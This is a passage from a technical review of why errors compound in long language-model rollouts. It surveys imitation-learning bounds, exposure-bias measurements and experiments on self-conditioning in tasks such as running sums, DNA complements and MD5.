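The no-recovery assumption fits tasks where every step counts and no step can be taken back. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose such a task, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and they required every one to be correct. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, the chance of success in a single pass is effectively zero.

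Their system made every move correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. It called the model separately for each move, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and sampled answers until one led by three votes. If a single answer is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion steps. The lead needed to complete the whole task reliably grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. So long tasks can still succeed when (1−e)^T correctly gives the chance of success, provided that something outside the rollout, such as this voting, makes e small enough. The method needs steps that are easy to separate and answers that are easy to compare, and the researchers supplied the strategy.

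A calculation written out once, with no checking, is close to the no-recovery case, and so is an irreversible action by an agent, such as sending a payment. A chain of reasoning in which only the final answer counts is much closer to the two-state chain, because a wrong line does no lasting harm if the model corrects it later. How the output is scored matters as much as the model, because a rollout can't delete what it has written and can only correct it afterwards. A later correction is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but a proof checker that reads the whole text will still reject the wrong line. In a long factual article, one false claim needn't make the next one false, and the share of correct claims is more informative to a reader than the chance that all of them are correct.

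Many agent tasks involve both kinds of error. A coding agent can rerun its tests after most mistakes, but it can't restore a deleted database that had no backup. If 1% of departures from the track are permanent in the chain with e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, about 9% of rollouts fail permanently within 1,000 steps and about 60% within 10,000. The share of rollouts without a permanent failure still decays exponentially, but at roughly a hundredth of the rate given by LeCun's formula, in which every error is fatal.

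## What does learning theory guarantee about long rollouts?

The last section described how given error rates affect a long text. Learning theory connects those errors to training by bounding how far a rollout can go wrong if the model makes few mistakes on real prefixes or has trained on a certain number of texts. Most of the results come from imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert.

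Text generation fits this description. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. The expert is the source of the training text. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, so a language model is a policy. The simplest method of imitating the expert, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token prediction with log loss is behaviour cloning applied to text. Under teacher forcing, the model is trained only on the expert's states.

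Theorists judge a policy by its total reward over a run of T steps. For text, the reward could be a rating for every sentence or a single point if a program compiles. This choice strongly affects how the guarantees depend on length.

### Where the square comes from

The classical result is by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs. (In earlier sections ε was a divergence. Here it is an error rate.) If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

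$$J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where J is the expected total cost.

The argument is short for an expert that always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner only visits states the expert would also have visited, so ε applies to it. The chance of making any mistake in T steps is therefore at most εT. After a mistake, the learner may reach states the expert never visits, where ε doesn't limit its errors. In the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of εT² on the expected extra cost. The extra cost can't exceed T either, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

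Three states are enough to reach the bound. A run begins in a start state and moves to either a good state or a bad one, where it stays. Each step in the bad state has a cost of 1, and the expert always goes to the good state. Suppose the learner goes to the bad state 1% of the time and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. On the expert's runs, it can make a mistake only at the first of 1,000 steps, so its average error rate ε is 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. But in 1% of its own runs it spends almost all 1,000 steps in the bad state, so its expected cost is about 10, which matches εT². If the bad state led back to the good one after a single step, the expected cost would be 0.01.

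*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses the same layout with an expert that is itself random. The expert goes to the worse state 10% of the time and the learner 15%. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. The learner's error is 0.05 at the start and zero afterwards, which averages to 0.0005 per step, yet the learner loses 9.9 units of reward.

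A closer analogue of text appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. If a model has error rate ε when it sees the correct previous output, its expected number of mistakes in a rollout can reach

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

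For example, a model gives exactly this count if it should copy the previous bit but accidentally flips it with probability ε. After one flip, every later bit is wrong until another flip corrects the error. The numbers below use ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Expected mistakes on real prefixes | Expected mistakes in a rollout | Classical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
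| 10,000 | 10 | about 4,750 | 10,000 |

While εT is small, the number of mistakes grows quadratically with the rollout's length, at about εT²/2. Growth can't stay quadratic, because once the rollout is unrelated to the right answer, each further bit is wrong only half the time.

The bound also differs from LeCun's formula because it limits the total cost of a rollout, while the formula covers only whether the rollout contains any error. The bound grows with T² only when the cost can keep rising after the first error. If the whole text gets one score between 0 and 1, an error can add at most 1 to the cost, and the same argument gives εT instead of εT².

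### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The quadratic bound assumes the worst after a mistake because behaviour cloning may not show the learner how to correct one. A skilled driver, for example, rarely strays towards the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back.

Ross and colleagues separate two conditions for avoiding extra cost that grows with the square of T. The first concerns the task and depends on the recoverability constant u, which is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action by the learner can cause if the expert controls the rest of the run. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and doesn't depend on T. In the three-state example, u is almost T because even the expert can't leave the bad state.

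The other condition is that the learner must have a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. If that rate is ε′, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

We can prove this by comparing a run in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest with a run in which the learner controls one more step. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at that step, in a state the learner has reached. Letting the learner choose adds a cost of at most u times the chance that it disagrees with the expert there. Adding up these differences over all T steps bounds the extra cost of a run controlled entirely by the learner, compared with one controlled entirely by the expert. With u = 5, ε′ = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 5, whereas the classical bound for the same error rate on the expert's states is 1,000.

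A recoverable task alone isn't enough. A learner that has only seen the expert's states may still behave badly after a mistake, even where the expert would find the repair easy. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduce, deals with this by collecting the missing examples:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
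3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train the next policy on the whole dataset, then return to step 2.

The proof treats each round as a test of the current policy on new data. Certain learning methods guarantee that the average loss over the rounds approaches ε_N, the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy has a total extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. The simplest version of the theorem assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Because ε_N now includes loss in strange states, the guarantee is weak if the learner can't imitate the expert there, even with DAgger.

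Ross and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a linear controller that steered from small images. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. More laps of expert driving did not improve the behaviour-cloned controller, because the laps were all alike. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert avoided by jumping early.

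*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that querying the expert does not always help. It constructs tasks in which a learner that enters an unfamiliar state cannot avoid compounding errors, and on these tasks even an algorithm that can query the expert does no better than behaviour cloning. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, which is no better than the quadratic bound when u is close to T. The paper also proves that, for a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning from N runs has a regret of at most about |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states. This bound is too large to be useful for text, where the states are prefixes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ prefixes of length ten. Any useful guarantee has to rely on what a model learns from one prefix about others.

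For human text, step 3 is usually impossible as well, because nobody can ask the original writers how they would have continued a model's garbled paragraph. A larger model can provide that continuation for a smaller one at any prefix, and some of the on-policy training methods discussed later rely on this.

Many slips in text should have a low u. A competent writer continuing from "I took a walk walk" needs only a few words to get back to normal prose. A false step has a high u in a proof that must be entirely correct, because the expert can't delete it.

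### A guarantee that does not depend on length

All these bounds take the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how the error depends on the amount of training data, and got a much more favourable answer for behaviour cloning with log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues restate their theorem for text. It bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions P and Q over whole texts:

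$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2 = 2 - 2\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

This is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no text in common. Suppose training uses n independent texts to choose among M models, one of which is the true distribution P. By the chain rule, the model with the lowest total log loss also gives the whole set of texts the highest probability. The argument then has four steps.

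1. For a wrong model Q, the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) over real texts is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)), which equals 1 − D²/2, where D is the Hellinger distance from P to Q.
2. Multiply these ratios over all n training texts. The average of the product is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2).
3. Training can prefer Q to P only if the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is no more than the product's average.
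4. With M models, the chance that training picks any model at a squared distance of D² or more is at most M·exp(−nD²/2).

Setting this last chance equal to δ and solving for D² gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$D_H^2(P, \hat Q) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

for the chosen model Q̂. The length T doesn't appear anywhere. With 1,000 candidate models, 10,000 texts and δ at 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0023 and the distance itself at most 0.048. Take any score between 0 and 1 for a whole text, such as whether a program compiles. The average score of rollouts can fall below that of real texts by at most the Hellinger distance, so by at most 4.8 percentage points here, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000. For a deterministic expert the limit is four times the squared distance, which is under one point.

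This is consistent with the quadratic bound being tight, because the error rate ε isn't constant. It falls as the runs get longer, since the same few mistakes are spread over more steps. In the three-state example, n recorded runs contain n examples of the decision at the start, however long the runs are, so a good learner should get that decision wrong with a probability of about 1/n at most. Averaged over T steps, ε is then at most about 1/(nT), so εT² is at most about T/n, which is 1/n of the largest possible cost, T.

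Besides log loss, the theorem requires that neither ln M nor the maximum total reward grow with the length of the text. If the model had separate parameters for each position, M would be a product of T numbers and ln M would grow in proportion to length. Sharing parameters across positions, as transformers do, avoids this. If each token can add a point to the reward, the maximum total is T and the guarantee on the total loosens accordingly. Foster, Block and Misra also found that other common losses, such as squared error, can depend on length even when one of the models is correct.

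The theorem is consistent with the result by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, that the total KL divergence can be at least T/(4n), because rare failures affect the two distances differently. A type of prompt that makes up 1/n of the data may be missing from the training set. If the model loses one nat per token on it, the prompt adds T/n to the KL divergence but at most 2/n to the squared Hellinger distance, which has an upper limit for every text. KL divergence can therefore grow with length even if the share of texts on which the model fails stays the same, because the loss on those few texts keeps growing.

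Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments with Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and an Atari game. Regret did not grow with the horizon in either, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. These results show that behaviour cloning can avoid compounding errors in practice as well as in theory, though imitating an expert at one game is much simpler than imitating all the people who write text on the web.

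The guarantee also depends on M, the number of possible models. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln M is about 11 billion. By this crude count, reducing the squared distance to 0.01 would take about 2.2 trillion independent texts. More refined ways of counting models give smaller numbers, but the theorem is still better evidence that length need not increase the error than that any particular language model is close to the true distribution.

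### When no model in the class is right

The remaining assumption, that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, is the one Rohatgi and colleagues drop. They compare the trained model with the best model in the class:

$$D_H^2(P,\hat Q) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{Q} D_H^2(P,Q) + \text{statistical error}$$

The statistical error vanishes as the number of texts grows. C is the approximation factor. If C is 1, training with unlimited data finds a model as good as the best available. If C grows with length, training can produce a poor model even when a good one is available.

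Their example for log loss has only two models to choose from. The table illustrates it with a length of 1,000 tokens and probabilities chosen for convenience. Both models are perfect on every prompt except the two shown.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare prompt, 0.01% of texts, answer is 1,000 b's | Gives each b a probability of 0.1 | Perfect |
| Common prompt, 23% of texts, answer is 1,000 a's | Perfect | Gives the first a a probability of 0.8, then perfect |
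| Average log loss per text | 0.23 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Share of rollouts with a wrong answer | 0.01% | 4.6% |

Model B has the lower log loss, even though its rollouts are wrong 460 times as often. Model A fails only on the rare prompt, but under teacher forcing that failure adds 2.3 nats at each of the 1,000 tokens, whereas a user would count the answer as wrong once. Model B's failure happens at one token, so it adds little to the loss despite spoiling many more answers. If the answers had 200 tokens and the prompt frequencies were unchanged, A would have the lower loss.

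The damage in this example comes from training, which makes the model worse at a frequent decision in order to improve thousands of predictions in texts that have already failed. Errors don't build on one another, and neither model drifts. More data wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change either model's loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, the factor for log loss is at most about T ln W for a fixed chance of failure. W, which is 10 in the table, is the largest ratio of a token's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The example shows that the factor can grow in proportion to T ln W. The factor has no finite limit if a model may give a real token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Mixing some of the true probability into the model's during training removes the dependence on W, but this requires knowing the true probabilities, as a developer does when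 distilling one model into another.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better loss per token would largely fail to solve the problem. They consider any procedure that fixes the model's predictions one position at a time, without looking ahead. At each position, it may use its own earlier choices and the exact true distribution up to that point. They construct a class of models for which every such procedure has a factor that grows at least in proportion to T. A prediction that looks best at one position may fit badly with the predictions available later, and the procedure can't go back to change it. The result covers any sum of losses per token when the positions share no parameters. It even covers forward training, an older interactive method that trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies reach.

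This barrier is less serious in practice than it sounds. Transformers share parameters across positions, so a loss summed over tokens can take later positions into account. Also, the best model in the construction is at a squared distance of only 2^(−T) from the truth. For a text of 20 tokens, that is about one in a million, and multiplying by 20 still gives a negligible error. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat. It doesn't apply to their two-model example, so the case against plain log loss is stronger than the case against every possible loss per token.

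The training data contain enough information to do better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator achieves a factor that doesn't grow with length. It compares two models at a time by the probabilities they assign to whole texts, and passes each ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1, so one text counts for at most 1, however long it is. In the comparison above, a text with the rare prompt counts about 1 against model A. A text with the common prompt counts only 0.056 against model B, but there are 2,300 times as many of them, so the ρ-estimator chooses A.

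The ρ-estimator has to find the model that does best in its worst comparison with a rival, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for large classes of models. Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simplified language model, which computes its next-token probabilities from a fixed list of features and learns only their weights. Even for this model, no efficient algorithm can reach a factor that stays constant or grows like a power of ln T if learning parity with noise is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Learning parity with noise means finding a hidden subset of bits from examples labeled, with occasional errors, as having an odd or even number of 1s in that subset.

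The hardness proof doesn't rule out an intermediate factor of √T, and it doesn't apply to a learner that can see the true probabilities. For vocabularies of two tokens, the same researchers give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about T/K, but the data and computing time it needs rise steeply with K.

### What carries over to large language models

The theorems conflict less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate on expert states and allow the worst possible behaviour elsewhere. Foster, Block and Misra let the error rate fall with data and assume that the model can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues study which guarantees still hold when it can't. Whether a language model's long rollouts are reliable depends on which of these assumptions fit it.

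| Assumption | Does it hold for large language models? |
|---|---|
| The same parameters serve every position | Yes, for transformers |
| Training minimises log loss on expert text | Yes in pretraining and instruction tuning, not in reinforcement learning |
| The total reward has a fixed limit | Yes if one score judges the whole answer, no if every error counts separately |
| Some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution | Unlikely for web text, more plausible for narrow formal tasks |
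| Prompts in use follow the training distribution | Often not |
| Training finds the best model in the class | Only roughly, and noise in training can itself grow in rollouts |
| An expert can label the model's own prefixes | Not for human text, but a teacher model can in distillation |
| An expert could repair a mistake cheaply | For most slips of wording, not for irreversible actions |

The row about the true distribution is probably the most important. A finite network can't be expected to reproduce the distribution of everything people write, and Rohatgi and colleagues cite a growing body of experimental work in which this misspecification is a suspected cause of compounding errors. Likewise, a small student model in distillation can't be expected to reproduce its teacher's distribution. But a model trained to continue a simple formal language may well be able to match its source exactly,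 and then length alone is no reason to expect failure.

But Hellinger distance is also a very strict standard for long texts. In the four-word example, the squared distance over a single word is 0.006, but if the same harmless mistake recurs independently 1,000 times, it reaches 1.91 out of a possible 2. If the best available model is already that far from the true distribution, a bound that multiplies its error by a constant or by T guarantees nothing useful, even though the model's text might read perfectly well. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for language-model pretraining, and they leave open what should replace it. A useful guarantee about readable text would need a distance that ignores harmless differences in word frequency but still increases when the text derails.

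## Does a model's own output make its next steps worse?

Learning theory gives an upper bound on the harm that self-generated prefixes could do, but researchers have to measure how much they do in a given model. They do this by changing the text the model has to continue and comparing what it writes next. Late in a rollout, the context contains the model's own mistakes, but it is also longer, and the steps themselves may be harder, so researchers have to separate these effects.

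### An early dispute over ordinary prose

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing, then had it continue four kinds of prefix: real text, its own samples, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own samples. If errors compounded, the real text should have led to clearly better continuations. Even after shuffled prefixes, the model returned to fairly good prose.

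They defined two measures of the effect. EB-M compares the quality of whole continuations:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score of continuations of real prefixes}}{\text{score of continuations of the model's own prefixes}}$$

The score can be any measure for which higher is better, such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with real text. An EB-M of 1.05 would mean real prefixes improve the score by 5%. With prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens after a short prompt, EB-M stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 on every score. Shuffling the real prefixes raised the BLEU ratio to 1.06 at 20 tokens and 1.10 at 60, so EB-M can detect a badly damaged prefix.

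EB-C compares errors in the next-word distribution:

$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim Q}\big[d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\big[d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big]}$$

Here d is a distance between two distributions. Suppose the first letter of a text is A or B with equal probability, but a model writes A 90% of the time. For the model's prediction of the second letter, d is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. The average error is 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.36 on prefixes the model wrote, so EB-C is 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8.

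Computing EB-C requires the true distribution, so He and colleagues treated samples from a large trained model as "real" text and trained a smaller model on them. EB-C was between 1.00 and 1.03 for prefixes the smaller model wrote and didn't rise with prefix length, compared with about 1.9 for shuffled prefixes. The damage from a shuffled prefix shrank as the model wrote more of its own text after it, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored continuations of real prefixes only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality than continuations of model-written ones, and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the context.

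He and colleagues also argue that likelihood training probably wouldn't produce a model like the one with A and B. That model most often writes the prefix it handles worst, while training usually makes a model better at prefixes that are common in the data and less likely to write rare ones. The argument is reasonable for prefixes that appear in the data, but weaker for one like "I took a walk walk", which hardly ever appears, because the loss barely penalises a small probability of writing it.

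Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They borrowed the idea of regret from imitation learning and added up the model's divergence along its own rollouts:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim Q}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

R(T) is the step-by-step sum from the first section, except that the prefixes come from the model. With an average divergence of ε per step on real prefixes, the total over T steps would be Tε if errors did not accumulate. The excess error is the percentage by which R(T) exceeds Tε.

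The tested model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as a substitute for the true distribution. The tested model generated texts of up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each. The excess grew roughly linearly with length. It was 39% for plain sampling, 61% when the model always took the most probable token, and 70% for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one.

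Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic, which seems too strong. If the excess rises in a straight line to 39%, going from half to full length multiplies the total error by 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. The results do show error accumulating, but far less than in the worst case in their analysis, T²ε, which would be an excess of about 50,000% at 500 steps. That limit doesn't strictly apply to their measure, because a log ratio can be arbitrarily large at a single step.

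They also report that log perplexity correlates at 0.9997 with per-step error on real prefixes but at only 0.40 with regret per token. The first correlation is almost guaranteed by the definitions, since the two quantities differ by little more than a constant. Both correlations are across different lengths of text for one model, so they show that perplexity doesn't capture how error grows along a rollout, but not that it fails to rank models.

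Length accounts for much of the disagreement between the papers. He and colleagues measured the extra error at one step, mostly after 60 tokens or fewer, while Arora and colleagues added it up over hundreds of tokens. If the total excess rises linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, the extra error at token 60 alone is about 9%. That is still more than the 1–3% He and colleagues found, but much closer to it than 39% is.

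The measures also differ in how much a few bad rollouts can affect them. The distances in EB-C have an upper limit at every step, whereas a few rollouts stuck in a loop can dominate a sum of log ratios. EB-C is also a ratio, so a model that predicts badly everywhere can score close to 1. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignores its context would pass their test, and their small model had a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text, compared with 24 for the large one. The log-ratio measure relies on a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, which is a doubtful standard for garbled or repetitive text because such text is unlike anything in its training data. He and colleagues also tested prefixes of real text in which they had replaced a set share of the tokens with random ones. At a share of 30%, the continuations scored about 10% worse, but random tokens may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

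### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which a program can count every error. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an integer from −99 to 99. In every turn the user names one or more of the words, and the model has to add their values to a running total and report the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The table uses four values from their prompt, with an invented error in the third turn.

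| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's total | Total right? | Update right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | 3 | No | No |
| 4 | cable, −32 | −39 | −29 | No | Yes |

Turn accuracy is the share of correct updates. In turn 4 the total is still wrong, but the model has made no new mistake, so the turn counts as correct. If turn accuracy falls during a run, the model is making new mistakes more often, not just carrying an old one forward.

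Turn accuracy did fall. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake. When the researchers tested the operations separately, models remained almost perfect at looking up a value and at adding two numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when a model had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when it also had to look them up.

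The fall in accuracy could come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in the format of the model's own answers, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

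Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as it contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Under this explanation, a model trained to continue text in the way it began is more likely to produce a wrong total after a list of wrong totals.

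Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found self-conditioning in a task with no running total. The model has to write the complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G, so each correct letter depends only on the matching input letter. They corrupted correct letters or repaired wrong ones in answers that models had written, then had the model generate a later letter again.

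A higher share of errors made the next letter less likely to be right. Errors across the whole answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters, and corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than repairing them raised it. Length also had a separate effect, but 95% of the eventual drop in accuracy came within roughly the first 67 letters. This estimate relies on statistical adjustment, because the researchers didn't vary length directly. The task requires some memory, since the model has to track its position in the input. A corrupted answer may make it lose its place, which would explain some of the harm even if the model had no tendency to imitate errors.

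### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 did not fall, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, leaving less for the model to imitate. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

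Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same result, as Gemma3 models still made more errors when the history contained flawed reasoning. Prompts to recheck the total at every turn helped these models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This is possible in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

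Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in one turn. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Developers have since replaced those last four models, so these counts don't show current limits.

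Later work shows that reasoning doesn't protect a model from every error in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions to it, and told the models to check these solutions before solving the problem. Across eight tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems, but it fell from 91% to 85% on a set from another competition.

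Labeling the solution as wrong didn't remove the effect. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each attempt is a small tree of operations, so a program can measure how similar two attempts are. After seeing a wrong attempt, models produced new attempts that were closer to it in structure than the ones they produced from scratch. This was generally true even when the model had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong.

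These findings are compatible with the running-sum result, where the wrong answers belonged to earlier turns and a thinking model could work out its answer without using them. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the model a wrong solution to the same problem it had to solve. Most of their tests used solutions written by other models, but the effect also appeared with a model's own output. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous attempt, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate.

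### A ledger scored part by part

Error rates can rise for reasons other than earlier errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three parts of a 400-step task separately. At each step, the model receives a record with a four-character code and two integers. It must write one line containing a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copied token. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. Serval ran Qwen3-8B 20 times without thinking mode and fed the model's own answers back throughout.

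The hazard of a duplicate-recognition error rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. The hazard of an error in processing the current record stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step, although the data don't rule out a modest rise. A second set of runs on another machine gave almost the same hazards for duplicate-recognition errors.

The rise in duplicate errors came partly from repeats that the model missed after long gaps and partly from new codes that it reported as duplicates. Serval placed repeats 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after a code first appeared, and the long gaps can occur only late in a run. For gaps of 5 and 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. For the longer gaps, it missed 28 of 160. The model reported 1 of 3,860 new codes as a duplicate before step 200 and 39 of 3,740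 after it, perhaps because the stored codes had become harder to tell apart.

To test for self-conditioning, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history. The error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This comparison includes only eight errors, but it suggests that the rate would have risen even without earlier mistakes. In this task, a rollout may get worse with length simply because the model has more to remember.

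The counter behaved differently. After step 100, Serval changed one of the model's own lines so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, so it made no new mistakes as measured by turn accuracy, but every count after the change was wrong. A single error can therefore make the rest of an output wrong without making further errors more likely, as with the copied bit in the last section.

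When Serval added a line with the correct count before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. In the two-state chain described earlier, this raises the chance of returning from about zero to at least one half per step. The correct count came from outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found the mistake by itself.

The counter had otherwise been perfect, but adding a block of irrelevant text before each record led to counter errors in all 20 runs within 400 steps. Serval then ran a shorter experiment to see what would prevent these errors.

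| Text added before each record | Runs with a counter error in 200 steps | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |

A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, as it added only one correct number to a long history of wrong ones. Of 15 runs that had gone wrong, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again. In 5 others, the model continued from its own wrong number as if there had been no reminder.

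Models kept the counter perfectly without added text, but failed at the running sum within a few turns. Adding one to the previous line is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it to a total, and a model can do it by continuing an obvious pattern. Serval notes that the stability of such a simple counter is weak evidence about other kinds of state.

### One wrong number in 196 steps

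Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested models on MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint, or digest. A single mistake in the calculation ruins the result. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them in 64 rounds. In each round, the model calls three software tools, which look up constants, compute a function and mix the result into a new number. The model must then shift the four numbers by one place and pass them on. With two calls at the start and two at the end, the total is 196 dependent calls. The tools do the arithmetic exactly, so most of the difficulty is in carrying the right numbers from one call to the next.

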